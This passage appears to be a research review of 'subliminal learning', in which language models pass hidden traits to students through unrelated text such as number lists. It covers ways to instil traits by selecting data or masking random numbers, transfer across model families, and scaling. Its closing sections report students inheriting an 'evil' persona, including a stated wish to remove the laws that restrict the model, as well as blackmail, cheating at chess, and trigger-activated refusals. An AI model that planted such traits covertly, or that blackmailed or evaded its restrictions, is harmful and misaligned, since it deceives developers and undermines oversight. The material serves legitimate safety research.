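Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation that ignores the inside of the model altogether. They picture a model as an enormous table. Each row is a system prompt $s$, each column is a user prompt $p$ with a response $r$, and each cell contains the log probability of that response. Their hypothesis, called log-linearity, is that the table has a simple structure:

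$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a vector for the system prompt and $\psi(p, r)$ is a vector for the exchange. Each has roughly 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), the notes of a lecture by one of the researchers, reports that earlier measurements showed this structure in a range of modern models. It is absent in untrained models and emerges during pre-training.

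If the hypothesis holds, an owl-loving prompt changes the log probability of any exchange by about

$$\langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\; \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty system prompt. A number list has nothing to do with owls, yet this quantity will rarely be exactly zero. For lists written by the prompted teacher its true average can't be negative, because it is the KL divergence between the teacher with and without its prompt. Over thousands of lists the small contributions add up. Fine-tuning then moves the student in the direction that the prompt would have moved it.

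An unexpected consequence is that nobody needs to generate any text. It should be enough to pick suitable examples from a dataset that already exists. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, which developers use to train assistants. Each item contains a prompt, a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. The researchers give a model a system prompt for the target behaviour and score each item by

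$$w = \log \frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p, s]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p, s]} - \log \frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p]}$$

Logit-linear selection scores each preference pair by how much a system prompt increases the gap in log probability between the preferred and rejected responses. If the gap is 2.0 without a system prompt and 2.3 with one that tells the model to answer in Spanish, the score is 0.3. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them without any system prompt.

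In the main example, the original dataset contained no Spanish, yet the student answered in Spanish. The same method produced preferences for particular animals and the persona of an evil ruler, even though the researchers had removed examples directly related to the target. It also worked when the student and the scoring model came from different model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats the procedure and compares the selected items with a random subset of the same data. Students trained on the selected items showed more of the target trait.

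Selection appears to work better on preference data than on ordinary fine-tuning data. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary datasets are less diverse and all their examples also push the model towards whatever behaviour the dataset was meant to teach.

The success across model families is also the main difficulty in applying this explanation to number lists. The theory assumes that the vectors $\psi(p, r)$ are roughly the same in all models. If that were true of number lists, Cloud and colleagues' owl numbers should have reliably passed the owl preference to Qwen, but they did not. The assumption may hold for English prose, which all these models have learned to process in similar ways, and fail for lists of digits. In that case, the selected responses may also contain hints of the trait that a human reader or a filter would miss, and the transfer would be partly semantic.

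Syla and Li's lecture notes also claim that such effects bring out tendencies the student already had instead of transmitting new information, which seems too strong. The claim is plausible for Spanish or an evil persona, but it doesn't fit Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, in which a student partly learned to predict the outputs of a random neural network. That student, however, learned from the teacher's probabilities.

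### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues examined the models' internals to test their idea that the teacher's prompt acts like a steering vector, which the student then copies. They tested it mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, with LoRA students trained on 10,000 number lists.

To extract the teacher's vector, they run the untrained model on a set of number prompts $x$, once with the cat-loving system prompt and once with a neutral one. They read the activations $h_0$ at the marker that opens the model's reply and average the difference:

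$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

The student's vector is the average change that training has made to the activations $h_S$ on the same prompts, with the neutral system prompt both times:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Neither calculation uses a question about animals. The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily during training but stayed at about 0.1 in control students trained on ordinary numbers.

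Two vectors can point the same way without either causing the preference to transfer, so the researchers also intervened on each one. They first removed the teacher's vector from its activations while keeping the cat-loving prompt. Students trained on the resulting lists showed almost none of the usual effect. The researchers then removed the prompt and added only the vector, and students trained on those lists did acquire the preference.

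Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it name the animal significantly more often. Resetting a trained student's activations along this one direction to the untrained model's values, while leaving everything else unchanged, removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Results were similar with Python code, with ordinary instructions and answers paraphrased by a teacher that preferred tigers, and with a teacher that got its preference from fine-tuning.

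The account also gives a reason why preferences for some animals pass to a student and others don't. If a model has no strong internal representation of raccoons, the prompt "You love raccoons" yields a vector that does little on its own, and a student that learns this vector will not become fond of raccoons. For 16 animals, the researchers compared how often the steered model named the animal with how often a trained student did. In Qwen the correlation was 0.75. Steering could not induce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences passed to a student. Steering did induce a strong preference for peacocks, which students had not picked up after two passes through the data but had after ten.

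Students learn the vectors used to steer their teachers even when those vectors have no recognisable meaning. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students' activations still shifted in the corresponding direction, but the students showed no visible trait. Steering with vectors for happiness or for talking like a pirate did produce a visible change. A student can therefore learn a vector without acquiring a visible trait, and a test of behaviour would not detect that learning.

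To explain why number lists rarely pass a trait from one model family to another, the researchers steered Qwen and OLMo, each with its own vector for the trait. They then measured how well each steered model predicted number lists from a teacher with that trait. Steering reliably helped a model predict lists from its own family, but it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. This fits the researchers' view that a vector's side effects on digits are specific to each model.

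In Qwen, adding the student's vector did not reproduce the full preference for cats, and removing it did not eliminate the preference, so the researchers don't claim that one vector explains everything. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each test. The vector they added to Qwen to replace the teacher's prompt came from layer 23 and had three times its natural length, while the vector they removed came from layer 20. The tests show that a vector can have these effects, but choosing the settings separately makes the effects look more consistent than they are.

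### Teachers that really are steered

If subliminal learning is the copying of a steering vector, it should work especially well when the teacher's trait is itself a steering vector. Morgulis and Hewitt tested this with four open models, setting each trained vector to the highest strength at which the teacher still wrote proper number lists. Steered teachers passed on animal preferences in all four models, while prompted teachers did so to a meaningful degree only in Qwen2.5-7B.

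A tendency to say a whole sentence could also pass to students. The researchers tested eight sentences, including "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Prompting the teacher to answer everything with the sentence had no effect on students. Students trained on number lists from steered teachers consistently gave the sentence a higher probability, although they still seldom said it.

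The student copies the teacher's steering precisely enough to show which part of the network was steered. When Morgulis and Hewitt steered only the teacher's later layers, the student's activations also changed most in later layers. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student generally shifted the opposite way. By training only a vector, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, they recovered one close to the original from the lists alone. When they added this recovered vector to Qwen, it answered neutral questions such as "Who are you?" with remarks about the superiority of AI, and GPT-4o could usually work out the hidden sentence from such answers.

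That recovery failed in preliminary experiments with prompted teachers, and Hadley and Gultepe had the same difficulty. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B students on lists from steered and prompted teachers. In students of steered teachers, the change in activations closely resembled the teacher's steering vector and peaked at the layer where they had applied it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although they liked the animal at least as much. When the researchers trained only a steering vector instead of a full LoRA student, the steered teacher's lists transmitted the preference better, but the prompted teacher's lists did not transmit it reliably.

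Hadley and Gultepe conclude that a student of a prompted teacher isn't learning a steering vector. They and Blank and colleagues compared the students with different vectors, which may explain why their conclusions seem to conflict. Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the cat-loving prompt itself, so it includes the prompt's whole average effect on the activations. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from the request "Tell me about cats", minus the average for 55 animals. What a student learns could resemble the first vector but not the second.

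The failure to train a vector on prompted data is harder to dismiss. A prompt changes activations and attention at every layer, but Hadley and Gultepe trained a vector at only one. A LoRA student can spread the change over the whole network, and the average of that change may still resemble a single vector and account for much of the student's behaviour. If so, both sets of results are possible, and a single vector would describe well what students learn from steered teachers, but less accurately what they learn from prompted ones.

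Chat formatting may also affect how the student learns the vector. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief and colleagues switched on a student's LoRA weights only at the fixed markers that the chat format places around each turn, and the student still showed the preference. When they switched the weights on everywhere except the markers, the preference disappeared. Blank and colleagues happened to read their vectors at one of these markers. Since the markers appear in both the number prompts and the questions about animals, a change tied to them would carry over from one to the other. Tang and colleagues' students were base models with no chat training, so the markers can't always be necessary, though other shared wording might have the same effect.

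### Skills that one vector does not reproduce

Dubiński and colleagues tested the account differently, by checking whether one vector can do everything a subliminally trained student can. They trained a vector directly on correct examples of a task, which gave it far better information than the student had. On the random network, this vector matched the student on familiar inputs but fell behind on shifted ones, with an R² of 0.11 against the student's 0.29. When they wrote the input numbers out as English words, the vector's R² was −0.13, worse than always guessing the average, while the student still reached 0.16.

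Results were similar for letter counting, where the task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a string of words. The students had trained on text sampled from the teacher, in this case its answers to unrelated instructions. The untrained model was right 27.3% of the time, adding the vector raised this to 48.8%, and the best student reached 59.8%. When the letter occurred 11 to 15 times, more often than in any of the teacher's training examples, the student got 11.1% right and the model with the vector got none right.

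These students had therefore learned more than their vectors could capture. But the vectors were applied at a single layer and only to the last token of the prompt, which is narrower than some of the interventions Blank and colleagues tested. Vectors at several layers might have worked better. The tasks were also skills, which require different outputs for different inputs, and a constant push in one direction is unlikely to produce them. Dubiński and colleagues accept that steering vectors may explain some subliminal transfer, and a preference for owls is a plausible example.

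Tang and colleagues question the prediction about which traits pass. In their small Pythia models, teachers with a more effective steering vector also transmitted more, as predicted, but the association was no longer detectable after the researchers controlled for how strongly each teacher expressed its preference. A strongly biased teacher would probably yield both an effective vector and lists that transmit its preference well, so the correlation doesn't show that the lists transmit the vector. Blank and colleagues made a slightly different comparison, using prompted chat models and different animals.

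### What remains when only the frequencies are left

These accounts all concern models and leave open what a corpus must preserve for a student to pick up the trait. Tang and colleagues tested how much of the trait the frequencies of the numbers can transmit on their own. They took the first number from each of 10,000 lists written by a biased teacher and counted how often each number occurred. They then had the unbiased base model write lists and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to these counts. The new lists preserved the teacher's number frequencies but not any connection between a number and its prompt or its neighbours.

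Across four traits and three versions of Pythia-160M, these artificial lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the teacher's real lists did. In four OLMo models with about a billion parameters, they passed on only 5% to 36% of a preference for elephants.

The Pythia result is surprising because shuffling had largely eliminated transfer in earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Mixing a teacher's numbers across all its responses keeps every number, so it preserves more than Tang and colleagues' counts of first numbers. The earlier studies used larger, instruction-tuned models and mostly gave teachers the trait through a prompt, while Tang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs directly on the preference. Any of these differences could matter. Tokenisation is unlikely to explain the gap between Pythia and OLMo, since their tokenisers are similar.

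Even within one model, the share of the effect that the artificial lists retained varied with the stage of pre-training. For a preference for dogs in Pythia-160M, they retained 62% at the end of pre-training but about all of it at two earlier checkpoints. When Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different checkpoints, the retained share depended mainly on the teacher. Some teachers apparently express a preference mostly through how often they write each number, and others through when they write it.

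The Pythia results are consistent with entangled tokens, which would change how often each number appears. But a steering vector that pushes the same way at every position would also change those frequencies. Divergence tokens explain the Pythia results less well, at least if the student has to see each choice in its original context. They are a more plausible explanation in OLMo, where removing the context eliminated most of the effect.

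### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They took 19,990 prompts of the usual kind and filled in the replies with whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn uniformly by a random-number generator.

They first trained a student on all of them. Then they estimated, for every number in the replies, whether training on it would push that student towards answering "elephant" when asked for its favourite animal. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on number $i$ and $Q$ is the loss on the answer "elephant", one small training step on the number lowers $Q$ in proportion to

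$$\nabla Q \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

This is the same dot product of gradients that appears in Cloud and colleagues' theorem. Long and Paulo subtracted the average for 16 other animals, so a high score meant a push towards elephants in particular. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists but masked the 27% of numbers with the lowest scores. The masked numbers stayed in the context but did not count towards the loss.

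Before training, Llama-3.2-1B named the elephant in 17% of its answers. After training with the anti-elephant numbers masked, it did so in 80%. Masking the same share of pro-elephant numbers brought the rate to almost zero, and masking numbers at random left it at 18% to 21%. The same lists could also make the model favour cats (from 2% to 54%), lions (13% to 47%) or wolves (4% to 45%). The rates for animals it rarely named, such as the snake, rose only to about 6% to 8%, and the rate for the polar bear hardly changed.

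The effect depended on many numbers rather than a handful. Long and Paulo divided the ranking into ten equal groups and masked one group at a time. The elephant's rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most pro-elephant group to 50% when they masked the most anti-elephant one. Masking the middle groups had about the same effect as random masking. This looks more like the sum of many weak correlations that Aden-Ali and colleagues describe than like the effect of a few decisive tokens, although uniformly random numbers can't have divergence tokens in the original sense.

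Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and say they don't know why the effect happens. It is strongest in models that store a multi-digit number as a single token, which suggests that the specific numbers matter, as in Tang and colleagues' frequency experiment.

In the experiment, one set of random lists made a model favour elephants, avoid them or prefer cats, depending on which numbers counted in training, so it is difficult to think of the trait as a message in the data. The information about elephants came from the model's own gradients and entered through the choice of numbers. Logit-linear selection is similar, because the responses existed before anyone chose a trait. A biased teacher may be doing something comparable without deliberate selection, by writing more of the numbers that its own network connects with owls. Syla and Li write that subliminal effects in general "are not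 mysterious encrypted messages" and attribute them to correlations between the data and directions already latent in the model.

If so, which trait a text carries depends on the student, and perhaps on how far the student has been trained. When Long and Paulo scored the numbers with the original model instead of the one already trained on random numbers, masking the anti-elephant ones raised the elephant's rate to no more than about 28%. The most effective numbers also differed between models, even those that differed only in random seed and data order. The effect of the preference data that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected depended less on the student, probably because different models respond far more similarly to English sentences than to three-digit numbers.

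## How closely related the models must be, and how much text it takes

When Cloud and colleagues announced subliminal learning in July 2025, they wrote that it occurs only if teacher and student share a base model. If so, a developer could train a student on text from an unrelated model without the student picking up that model's hidden traits. The theorem behind this claim covers only models that begin fine-tuning from the same weights, so it doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

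### Null results between unrelated models

In their original tests, Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer of animal preferences between models with different starting points, but they could have missed a small effect. They ran each pairing at least five times, using a different animal each time, according to their post for Anthropic. That is enough to detect an increase of tens of percentage points, but a one-point increase would be too small to distinguish from the variation between animals.

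Dubiński and colleagues got a clearer null result in 2026 with letter counting, a skill that had passed from one copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to another. They trained a model from a different family, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Nemotron then counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% before training and 9.3% for a control trained on the original Qwen model's answers. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. With 3,300 test questions, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so a gain of one point could have gone unnoticed.

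### Transfer between relatives of one small model

Tang and colleagues looked for small effects by using models whose differences they could control. PolyPythia is a set of variants of Pythia-160M that share an architecture but differ in their random starting weights or the order of their pre-training data. The researchers also used OLMo models with about a billion parameters, some pre-trained on different corpora. As in their other hard-label experiments, students trained on 10,000 number lists. The researchers measured the exact probability of the animal's name, which reveals smaller changes than counting sampled answers does.

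They tried many training settings, and most had little effect on unrelated pairs, so an average could have hidden a real effect in a few of them. They therefore counted exceedances. An exceedance is a student that gives the target animal a higher probability than any of the control students does. To see how many would occur by chance, they shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times and counted again. In 95% of the shuffles, exceedances made up no more than about 2% to 6% of the runs, depending on the pairing. The real students did better in every pairing:

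| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
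| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Teacher and student therefore don't need to share starting weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture, but the effect is usually far smaller when they are different models. The medians also overstate the effect for unrelated pairs, because they include only students that had already beaten every control. That excludes four fifths of the students in the group with different starting weights and data order. Untrained Pythia models give the target animals a probability of roughly 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points can double it, but nobody would notice the change in conversation.

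A few pairs of unrelated models showed large gains. In Pythia, the largest gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation might produce smaller gains. In OLMo, the training caused almost no such damage.

Partial kinship doesn't help consistently. Pythia students gained more if they shared their teacher's starting weights, but OLMo students did not.

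### The same recipe run twice

Some of the released PolyPythia models were supposed to differ from Pythia-160M only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues found the new random weights only in the files for step 0. By step 1, apparently because of a reset, Pythia-160M's own weights had replaced them. The models therefore shared Pythia-160M's starting weights and data order, but they still drifted apart, seemingly because the optimiser kept a trace of a gradient computed from the random weights. By the end of pre-training they were about as far from Pythia-160M as models with a different data order, and preferences passed between them much less well than between exact copies. The researchers had to train new models for the comparison in the table.

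They also repeated the original training of Pythia-160M with the same starting weights, data order and software version, but on eight processors instead of 32. Transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. Small numerical differences had probably accumulated over the 143,000 training steps. Strong transfer seems to depend on teacher and student having nearly the same final weights, which following the same training recipe does not guarantee.

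Models that different developers fine-tune from the same open base model come much closer to meeting this condition. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors helped two related models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, predict each other's number lists. This didn't work reliably between Qwen and OLMo.

### Larger models from different families

With more text, a trait can also pass between larger unrelated models. Dong and colleagues used a system prompt to give a Qwen teacher a false identity, such as GPT or Claude, and removed every name and alias from its output. They then trained a Gemma student on that output and compared it with a control trained on output from an ordinary Qwen teacher. Of the five identities tested, the student ranked "Qwen" first after 20,000 examples, "Llama" and "Mistral" after 50,000, and "GPT" and "Claude" after 100,000. Preferences for animals and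 plants passed less strongly and less consistently between families, but also grew with more data. Cloud and colleagues used 10,000 lists, so a shortage of text may explain part of their null result.

Some attitudes pass between model families more easily through English prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment towards Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan transferred through normal-looking text. Subtle references to the target survived the filters, so the text's meaning may explain the transfer.

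### Kinship and full distributions

How closely the models were related mattered much less when Tang and colleagues passed on the teacher's full distributions. In their on-policy experiments with small Pythia models, every student ended up with a stronger preference than its control, whether or not it shared starting weights, data order or corpus with the teacher. Copies of the same model had no consistent advantage.

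The researchers then tested 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and small models from two generations of Qwen. The preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of them. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired more of the preference from the foreign teacher than from a teacher made from its own base model. In five of those 13, the foreign teacher had the weaker preference of the two teachers.

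Open leakage through animal names probably explains much of this. The token "bear" has the same meaning for any student with the same vocabulary, so a student can learn from its probability without sharing the teacher's internal structure. Leakage would also explain why excluding those names from the top-ten loss left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The soft-label results therefore show that a developer can't rely on an unrelated teacher for protection if the student receives the teacher's probabilities, but they don't show that a hidden, model-specific signal crosses easily between models.

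### Good teachers and good students

Swapping the teacher and student can change the result considerably. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues, who call the teacher's base model the sender and the student's the receiver, studied how the abilities to send and receive develop during pre-training.

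When the teacher and student started as copies of the same checkpoint (a version of the model saved during pre-training), transfer through number lists stayed weak for much of pre-training and then rose sharply. Stronger preferences in later teachers can't explain the rise, because teachers made from early checkpoints already named their preferred animal almost every time.

To separate the two roles, the researchers paired 13 checkpoints of each model in every combination. Transfer from checkpoint $i$ to checkpoint $j$ was roughly the product of a sender factor and a receiver factor:

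$$T_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

With a correction for how close together the checkpoints were, this formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia models, and 90% to 97% for pairs left out of the fit.

Suppose model A has a sender factor of 0.8 and a receiver factor of 0.2, while B has 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying the sender's factor by the receiver's gives a transfer of 0.72 from A to B, 0.08 from B to A, and 0.16 between two copies of A. A developer who tested A only on itself would conclude that it hardly transmits anything, although it is a better sender than B. Pythia-160M at step 85,000 resembles A, because later checkpoints acquired more from its number lists than it did.

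In the soft-label experiments, the abilities to transmit and to acquire a preference both appeared much earlier. The ability to transmit emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Teachers from step 2,000 could pass a preference to students from step 8,000 or later. Later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000.

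### Rank, learning rate and the amount of data

Subliminal learning may also depend on the training method. If it happens only with LoRA, developers who train all of a model's weights have little reason to worry about it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists at a range of LoRA ranks. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, with the preference for cats passing best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Transfer was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

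These results also show that Cloud and colleagues underestimated how many preferences Qwen can transmit. They used only rank 8, at which an eagle preference passes weakly.

The inverted U depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, but with their scaling of the LoRA update, lower ranks need a higher one. A replication that Tang and colleagues cite tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the drop at low ranks disappeared. With 10,000 lists, neither rank 256 nor full fine-tuning produced transfer at any learning rate. With 250,000 lists, the preference transferred at every rank, and full fine-tuning came close to the same level of transfer as the number of lists approached one million.

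The decline on the right-hand side of the inverted U therefore reflects a shortage of data. This may be because a student with more adjustable weights has more ways to reproduce the teacher's numbers without acquiring the preference, and needs more text to rule them out. The decline doesn't always occur with LoRA, however, since transfer generally increased with rank when the same replication used preference data chosen by logit-linear selection.

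### The choice of optimiser

Full fine-tuning can also pass on a trait with only 10,000 lists, but this depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the adaptive optimiser usually used for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients.

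Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser. Their student models reached a similarly low loss with SGD but didn't acquire the teacher's preference. When a student trains on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher, the gradients have a small, consistent component along the teacher's steering vector. A few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate the SGD updates and obscure this component, whereas Adam scales down the updates to those weights. To test this explanation, they froze the tenth of the weights whose updates Adam would have scaled down most and gave all the others the same learning rate. Students trained with SGD then acquired the preference.

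Tang and colleagues transferred a preference using SGD without any such intervention. They made one Pythia-160M teacher that preferred dogs and one that preferred lions, then trained students on 10,000 lists from each for 20 passes, tuning the learning rate for each method. With LoRA, SGD passed on the preference at least as strongly as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but its best learning rate was several hundred times higher. With full fine-tuning, AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates. SGD produced some, but less than it had with LoRA, particularly for lions.

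The students that picked up the preference also lost much of their language ability. Their loss on ordinary text rose by about 1 to 4 nats per token, and one of the five dog students trained at the selected SGD learning rate predicted text no better than a model that uses only token frequencies. This damage doesn't explain the transfer, because training with AdamW could do at least as much damage without passing on the preference.

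Blank and colleagues had also tried full fine-tuning with SGD and found no transfer, but they don't state the learning rate. They also couldn't reproduce another group's success with SGD and LoRA. Because SGD needs a much higher learning rate, failure at one rate is weak evidence that transfer would fail at others. Morgulis and Hewitt found transfer under full fine-tuning with Adam when a steering vector gave the teacher its trait. Neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is therefore necessary, though both make transfer much easier with small amounts of data.

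### The system prompt as a switch

The other part of the case for calling subliminal learning an artefact is its dependence on context. Nief and colleagues trained students on lists from a wolf-loving teacher under one system prompt and asked for their favourite animal under another. The default prompt begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and the ChatGPT version replaces both names. At rank 32, the students named the wolf this often:

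| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each column, the student trained with the same prompt has the highest rate. The ChatGPT prompt itself probably makes "wolf" a more common answer, which would explain the 19.9% and 18.8% under that prompt without partial transfer. Students trained with two different prompts scored almost the same under it at every rank.

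The name in the prompt seems to trigger the preference. When the researchers applied the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen", most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. When they applied the weights everywhere except that word, the preference disappeared. Changing "Qwen" to "Claude" in both training and testing raised the rate for wolves at rank 32 from 50.4% to 74.4%, while a prompt of meaningless sentences left it at 10.8%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

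The switch controls a preference that isn't itself tied to the name. When the researchers copied internal activations from a student under the Qwen prompt into the original model under the ChatGPT prompt, the original model showed the preference too. Copying worked at many positions in the prompt, but not at the last token before the answer.

Context also matters in models without a chat format, but less. Tang and colleagues removed the example numbers from their students' training prompts and kept the teacher's continuations unchanged. After ten passes, the average gain in the probability of "dog" fell from 28 to 13 percentage points. The example numbers were random and the same for teacher and control, so they contained no information about dogs. They apparently helped the student interpret the numbers that followed.

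*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls subliminal learning "very brittle", because changing any one of many variables can remove it, and notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on. This is a reason to doubt that a given corpus will pass on a given trait, but it also makes a negative test weaker evidence that the trait is absent. A developer who tested the first student in the table under an empty prompt would see a rate of 12.9% and probably miss a preference that appears half the time under the default prompt.

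### What more text adds

Most of these experiments used about 10,000 examples, far fewer than developers use in practice. To measure the effect of more examples, Dong and colleagues gave teachers a preference for one of 16 animals or 16 plants and trained students on different amounts of unrelated output.

They checked whether the student preferred the right animal as well as how strong the preference was. Let $\Delta_c(n)$ be the student's score for animal $c$ minus the control student's score after $n$ examples. The localisation margin compares the target with its strongest rival:

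$$\Gamma(n) = \Delta_{\text{target}}(n) - \max_{c \neq \text{target}} \Delta_c(n)$$

If text from a teacher with a preference for tigers raises the student's score for tigers by 2 and its score for lions by 5, the margin for tigers is −3. The text has affected the student, but mostly by increasing its preference for lions.

The margin was positive for only 2 of the 16 animals after 1,000 examples, and for 14 after 40,000. For plants, the number rose from 2 of 16 after 10,000 examples to 11 after 100,000. With little data, students often drifted towards an animal similar to the one their teacher preferred, such as lions instead of other big cats, whales instead of dolphins, and owls instead of ravens or eagles. Nief and colleagues saw similar near misses, such as students of wolf-loving teachers naming the wolverine.

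More text makes the student's preference more precise as well as stronger. Dong and colleagues checked this by scaling up the LoRA weights of students that had trained on only a few examples meant to pass on a preference for a particular plant. In several cases, no amount of scaling made the student favour the intended plant, so training had moved it in a partly wrong direction. This fits Chen and colleagues' analysis, in which a student first learns the aspects of a trait that strongly affect the teacher's numbers and needs more data to learn the rest.

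Harmful traits also grew with scale. Students trained on number lists from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt answered 300 open-ended questions, and both language models and people judged the answers:

| Training data | Unsafe according to language models | Unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 lists | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 lists | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 lists | 33.7% | 38.0% |

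When asked for a wish, the student trained on 10,000 lists answered that it would end poverty, while the one trained on 40,000 answered that it would eliminate the laws restricting the model. But on a separate set of harmful requests, the probability of an answer starting with a refusal such as "Sorry" hardly changed. A developer who checked only refusals, or only a small pilot run, would have missed most of the problem.

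### New examples and repeated ones

A larger dataset usually means more training steps, which could strengthen a trait on their own. To separate the two effects, Dong and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 training examples and varied how many were unique. Students with more unique examples acquired the trait more strongly, although the benefit eventually levelled off. More unique data also helped at high ranks in the replication with tuned learning rates, as 40 passes through 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800.

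This fits Chen and colleagues' point that repeating a fixed sample doesn't correct its errors. New lists also include more of the positions where the trait affects the teacher's choice, so fewer accidental explanations fit all of them.

Students trained on a larger corpus can also show traits that do not appear in students trained on a smaller one. When Dong and colleagues gave a teacher both a favourite animal and a favourite plant, the preference that came first in the system prompt dominated in students trained on small datasets, and the other emerged as the data grew. Students trained on a mix of output from teachers with the two prompt orders showed both preferences more evenly. Testing each part of a corpus separately, or only a small sample of it, may therefore not predict what a student will acquire from the whole.

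## Which dispositions survive and which are lost

Most of the evidence on kinship and corpus size comes from tests of whether students pick up a teacher's favourite animal. Developers have more reason to worry about students that cheat, lie or respond to a hidden trigger. These behaviours depend on the situation, so they could be harder to pass on than a fixed preference.

The table below is ordered roughly from simple preferences to behaviour that bears on a model's values. The cat preference is the one Li and colleagues measured with number lists. Letter counting and chess come from Dubiński and colleagues, science questions and triggered refusals from *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), and blackmail and censorship from Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026).

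| Disposition or skill | Training text | Form | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for cats | Unrelated: number lists | Sampled | 2.9% | 91.1% | 90.1% | about 100% |
| Letter counting, LoRA on all layers | Unrelated: answers to general instructions | Sampled | 26.6% | 44.1% | 97.6% | 25% |
| Letter counting, LoRA on attention layers | Unrelated: answers to general instructions | Sampled | 26.6% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 48% |
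| School science questions | Unrelated: number lists | Sampled | 47.4% | 56.3% | 80.6% | 27% |
| Refusing when a trigger appears | Ordinary answers | Sampled | 1.5% | 1.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Refusing when a trigger appears | Ordinary answers | Top 1,000 probabilities | 1.5% | 85.5% | 100% | 85% |
| Cheating at chess | Unrelated: number lists | Top 32 probabilities | 7.3% | 58.3% | about 100% | 55% |
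| Blackmail in a test scenario | Ordinary answers | Sampled | 4.7% | 25.8% | about 100% | 22% |
| Denying facts that Beijing censors | Ordinary answers | Sampled | 1% | 35% | 44% | 79% |

For refusals, blackmail and censorship, the baseline is the untrained model. The other rows use control students, and the attention-only counting student is compared with the control from the other counting experiment. The rows also differ in models, amounts of text and training methods, so small differences mean little. Still, the complexity of a disposition clearly doesn't determine on its own how much of it survives, since sampled text passed on more of a tendency to deny political facts than of letter counting, and none of a simple rule about when to refuse.

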